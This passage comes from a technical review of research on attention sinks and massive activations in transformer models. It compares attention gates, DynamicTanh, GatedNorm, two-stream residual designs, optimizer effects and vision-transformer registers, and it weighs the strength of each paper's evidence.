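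| Fixed gate for each channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |

The extra normalization limits how much a block can add to the stream. It gets rid of most of the massive activation and leaves the sinks almost untouched. DynamicTanh squashes each entry separately:

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x)_k = \gamma_k \tanh(\alpha x_k) + \beta_k$$

A huge entry therefore can't shrink the others, as it does in RMSNorm. The model still formed sinks, in more heads than before.

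A gate multiplies the attention output $o$ by numbers between 0 and 1:

$$o' = \sigma(W_g x) \odot o$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $x$ is the token's current normalized vector. Such a gate can shut off a head's output when nothing in the context is relevant, so the head doesn't have to send its attention to the first token. Sinks and massive activations both nearly disappear if the gate depends on the current vector and each head or channel has its own gate. A fixed gate has much less effect. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks act as gates in models without a built-in gate, and that sinks and massive activations occur together because of the usual design, not because a model needs both to function.

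The runs were fairly short. The paper's text gives a budget of 100 billion tokens, but the listed 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens come to only 10 billion. The paper also gives only one result per design, so a difference of 0.1 in perplexity, or about 0.01 nats, may be noise.

### Removing outliers with and without a substitute

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that rescaling by outliers is essential to training. Most of its experiments use models with 2 billion parameters trained on 120 billion tokens. When a change added parameters, the researchers narrowed the feed-forward blocks to compensate.

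| Change | Largest value | Final loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Values clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Values clipped at 100 or at 10 | – | Training diverged |
| DynamicTanh | 73 | 2.216 |
| Attention gate | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Attention gate, values clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Attention gate and DynamicTanh | 32 | 2.041 |
| Attention gate and gated DynamicTanh | 53 | 1.969 |
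| Attention gate and PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Attention gate and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

Clipping caps every value in the stream during training. A cap of 100 makes training fail without an attention gate, but with one, even a cap of 10 raises the loss by only 0.003 nats. Disrupting the attention sinks therefore seems to cause most of the instability, while residual sinks (dimensions that are large at most tokens) contribute a small further benefit.

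PreAffine multiplies each coordinate by a learned number before normalization, so a moderate value in the stream can become large inside the normalization step and shrink the other coordinates. In a larger model, one of these multipliers reached 7.19, and the norm weight after it was only 0.06. The outlier had moved into the weights, so someone who inspected only the stream would have thought that the model had largely stopped using this kind of rescaling.

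GatedNorm rescales the output of normalization directly:

$$y = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x), \qquad y' = \sigma\big(W_2\,\mathrm{SiLU}(W_1 y)\big) \odot y$$

Between the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ is a narrow layer of, for example, 16 numbers. The researchers also tested GatedNorm in a model with 24.6 billion parameters, of which only a few billion are active for any one token. After 500 billion tokens, the average score over eleven benchmarks was 52.71 with an attention gate alone and 54.79 with GatedNorm added. With 4-bit numbers, the scores were 50.89 and 53.43. At this scale, the model with smaller outliers scored higher, although GatedNorm may help for reasons unrelated to outliers.

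### Where the two papers disagree

The two sets of results on massive activations are closer than the conclusions suggest. In both, an input-dependent attention gate for each head or channel makes the largest value smaller and leaves the loss the same or slightly lower. The 2-billion-parameter runs also provide some evidence against a strong reading of "essential". The gated model with every value capped at 10 finished with a loss of 1.960 nats, and the ordinary model with values up to 6,000 finished at 1.964.

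The results for DynamicTanh conflict. It made no difference to perplexity in the 7-billion-parameter model but raised the loss by 0.252 nats in the 2-billion-parameter model, a 29% increase in perplexity. The learning rate may explain much of this. In the smaller model, DynamicTanh worked only at a rate of 0.0005, while the ordinary model it was compared with used 0.0043. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used 0.0003 for their baseline, a rate at which DynamicTanh is probably stable. If RMSNorm's main advantage is that it allows higher learning rates, their setup would not show it. Training the ordinary 2-billion-parameter model at 0.0005 would show how much of the gap is due to the rate.

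Older work suggests that something other than a gate can replace normalization. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) removed the normalization layers from the attention and feed-forward blocks. To keep training stable, they scaled down what each block adds to the stream and normalized the queries and keys. At 100 million parameters, perplexity was 18.9 with their design and 19.1 with the standard one. The two designs had equal perplexity at 320 million parameters (16.2) and at 1.2 billion (13.9). The kurtosis of the activations was up to four orders of magnitude lower with their design. They used AdamW, a variant of Adam that tends to line up large values with coordinates, so the low kurtosis probably doesn't come from spreading a large direction over many coordinates. The largest of these models was trained on only 4.2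 billion tokens.

This design matches the ordinary model without an input-dependent gate. But it still rescales queries and keys, so it doesn't show that a model can work without any rescaling. The small values in the 7-billion-parameter runs don't show this either. In the earlier rescaling example, an entry of about 93 reduced the others to less than half their size, so the model whose largest activation was 92 may still rescale its features this way, depending on how large its ordinary entries are.

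GPT-OSS, which has a learned sink, and Qwen3-Next, which has an attention gate, both lack massive activations but still have residual sinks. They show that capable models can work without massive activations. But *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* doesn't compare them with matched versions that lack the learned sink or the gate, so it is unknown how much either feature helps or hurts the model.

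### Values that come back

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested whether outliers arise because the residual stream has two jobs, as a scratchpad for intermediate results and as the place from which the model reads its answer. Vemula split it into a scratch stream $D$, which blocks can overwrite, and an answer stream $C$, to which they can only add:

$$C_\ell = C_{\ell-1} + c_\ell\, P(D_\ell)$$

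Here $c_\ell$ is a gate between 0 and 1, and $P$ is a learned map. By the end of training, the model makes its predictions from $C$ alone. If the double role caused the outliers, $C$ should have stayed free of them.

It didn't in models of either 160 million or 290 million parameters. The table gives the results for the 290-million-parameter models. The first measure is the average absolute value of the largest dimension divided by that of the median dimension. The second is the largest dimension's size at the first token divided by its average size over all tokens.

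| Stream | Largest dimension relative to median | First token relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Standard model with normalized queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Two-stream model, answer stream | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| The same, with a stronger penalty on writing to it | 6.3 | 4.69 |
| Two-stream model, scratch stream | 17.8 | 2.63 |

The outlier in the answer stream is a quarter the size of the one in the standard model but much more concentrated on the first token. Penalizing writes to the stream concentrated the outlier further. Vemula takes this as evidence that the model needs the feature and rebuilds it wherever it reads its answer.

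A simpler possibility is that the outlier in the answer stream is a copy of the one in the scratch stream, with no training pressure to remove it. Both are in dimension 22, and the answer stream receives its content from the scratch stream through $P$, which starts out as the identity. The experiment also keeps softmax attention, so a sink is as useful in the scratch stream as before.

Normalizing queries and keys gave about the same perplexity without concentrating attention on the first token, which is evidence that a model doesn't need that structure. But the comparison is loose, because each design was trained only once. Perplexity at 290 million parameters ranged from 55.4 to 57.7, a spread of 0.04 nats. It was lower at 160 million parameters, about 41, which suggests that the larger models had not finished learning.

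Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) found, in *Which the Eye Fears*, that the matrices that take input from the stream in a trained model give unusually little weight to the massive coordinates. Later blocks therefore barely respond to these values and don't correct them, though they keep adding to them. The researchers retrained a model with 1.28 billion parameters, preventing some of these matrices from learning to give the massive coordinates so little weight. With the attention value matrices frozen at random orthogonal settings, the largest activation fell only from 2,270 to 2,080. When the matrices could learn but had to stay orthogonal, it was 2,120. Freezing the feed-forward input matrices lowered it to 681.

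Perplexity went from 14.21 to 14.67, 14.24 and 13.67, respectively, so the model with the smallest values again had the lowest perplexity. In all three, the outputs of the remaining input matrices still didn't depend on the massive coordinates. Massive activations evidently don't depend on any one set of input matrices, but the experiment can't show that the model needs them, because it doesn't give the model another way to do what they do.

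A gate can also fail to replace sinks if the model doesn't learn to close it. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained models of about a million parameters for 1,500 steps. Adding a gate reduced the largest activation, averaged over layers, from 74.9 to 36.2. The first token's share of attention fell from 31.6% to 26.1%, but the researchers call that comparison inconclusive because the three runs without a gate ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%.

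Their gate had an average value of 0.686, so it was open most of the time. Rizwan and colleagues report that in a 15-billion-parameter model Qiu and colleagues trained in 2025, the average was 0.116 and the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. A version of that model in which all heads shared a single gate score also had smaller activations, but the first token still received 30.1% of attention. Both studies therefore found that activations shrank while attention sinks remained, as did the 7-billion-parameter run with one gate per token.

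Rizwan and colleagues also changed what the model had to learn. The model's task was to find a planted value in a sequence and give it at the end. When they scored only that answer, instead of also scoring predictions at every position, the first token's share of attention fell to 4.9%, and the model found the value about as often (33.3% of the time, compared with 32.0%). Returning any value from the sequence would score 25%, so neither model was good at the task. The result still suggests that sinks form because heads must produce an output at many positions where they have nothing useful to read. An ordinary language model can't avoid this, since it has to predict every token.

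### What the optimizer contributes

The optimizer can make a value grow or shrink without improving the model. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues turned off weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero at each step, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275 while perplexity worsened from 10.1 to 10.4. Doubling the training text reduced the largest activation to 1,848 and perplexity to 9.5, but raised the share of heads with a sink to 63.3%.

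McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, explain the size as a balance between growth and decay. Let $w$ be the weights that write to one coordinate of the stream, $g$ their gradient, $\lambda$ the strength of the decay and $\eta$ the learning rate. A training step $w \leftarrow w - \eta(g + \lambda w)$ changes the squared length of $w$ by approximately

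$$2\eta\,\|w\|^2\,(G - \lambda), \qquad G = \frac{-\,w \cdot g}{\|w\|^2}$$

The weights therefore grow if $G$ exceeds $\lambda$ and shrink otherwise. In Pythia-410M, where $\lambda$ is 0.01, $G$ was only about 0.0001 for the large coordinates, so the raw gradient could not have maintained them. But AdamW divides each gradient by its recent typical size, which greatly amplifies small, persistent gradients. After this step, the gradient's effect was stronger than the decay. In the paper's own training runs, the peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so four times as much decay would roughly halve it.

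Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also found that the next AdamW step would enlarge the massive activations, mostly because of the optimizer's running averages of past gradients. A large value can therefore persist even if keeping it does little to reduce the loss. Which coordinates hold the largest values depends largely on chance. McClendon and colleagues found no overlap among the top three coordinates in three versions of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random seed.

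This fits Kaul and colleagues' 2024 experiments, which reduced outliers by changing both Adam and the softmax. Bobby He and colleagues also reduced outliers that year with SOAP, an optimizer that adapts its steps along mixtures of coordinates instead of each coordinate separately. When they combined it with their normalization-free design in a 125-million-parameter model, using 8-bit numbers raised perplexity from 14.71 to 14.87, compared with a rise from 16.00 to 63.4 for the usual design trained with Adam. Park and colleagues later trained their 1.4-billion-parameter model, which had almost no excess kurtosis, on a trillion tokens. In both cases, changing the optimizer may have spread a large direction over many coordinates instead of removing it.

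Large values may also have a function that exists only during training. If $y = \gamma \odot x/\mathrm{RMS}(x)$ is the normalized input to a block, the gradient that flows back through the block to $x$ satisfies

$$\|\nabla_x L\| \le \frac{\max_k |\gamma_k|}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\,\|\nabla_y L\|$$

A sink token collects gradients from all the later tokens that attend to it, and a large root-mean-square size keeps their total small. In the opening example, a single entry with a value of 2,000 raises that size from 0.2 to 31, which lowers the bound more than 150-fold. McClendon and colleagues tested this by zeroing large coordinates one at a time. The gradient changed in inverse proportion to the vector's total size, whichever coordinate they zeroed. They also report that Chen and colleagues (2026) weakened the gradient that flows through the attention values during training, which suppressed massive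 activations but not sinks.

Removing the directions from a finished model could not reveal this function, because a model computes no gradients when it is only making predictions. The function might help explain why training diverged when values were capped at 100, though nobody has measured the gradients in those runs.

### Registers in vision transformers

Retraining a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches, can move its large values to different tokens. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) reports that Darcet and colleagues found extremely long vectors at some patches in uninformative parts of an image, such as plain background. They retrained the model with a few extra tokens, called registers, that stand for no part of the image, and the long vectors then formed at the registers instead of at the patches. The 2025 paper gets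 a similar effect without retraining by finding the neurons that create the long vectors and redirecting their output to an added token.

A researcher who looked only at the patches would conclude that the large values had gone. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) defines outliers as the longest 2% of vectors in each model, so every model has some, and a researcher also can't tell from their number whether registers removed them.

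These vectors vary between inputs, whereas the massive activations in Llama 2 are nearly constant. *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025), summarizing the original work, notes that tokens with long vectors were worse than others for reconstructing their own patch but better for tasks that depend on the whole image. *YARD* (2026) uses registers to reduce errors in models that describe images, and likewise relies on them to keep a coarse impression of the scene without local detail. Replacing the long vectors with an average vector would remove that information, even if it preserved their length.
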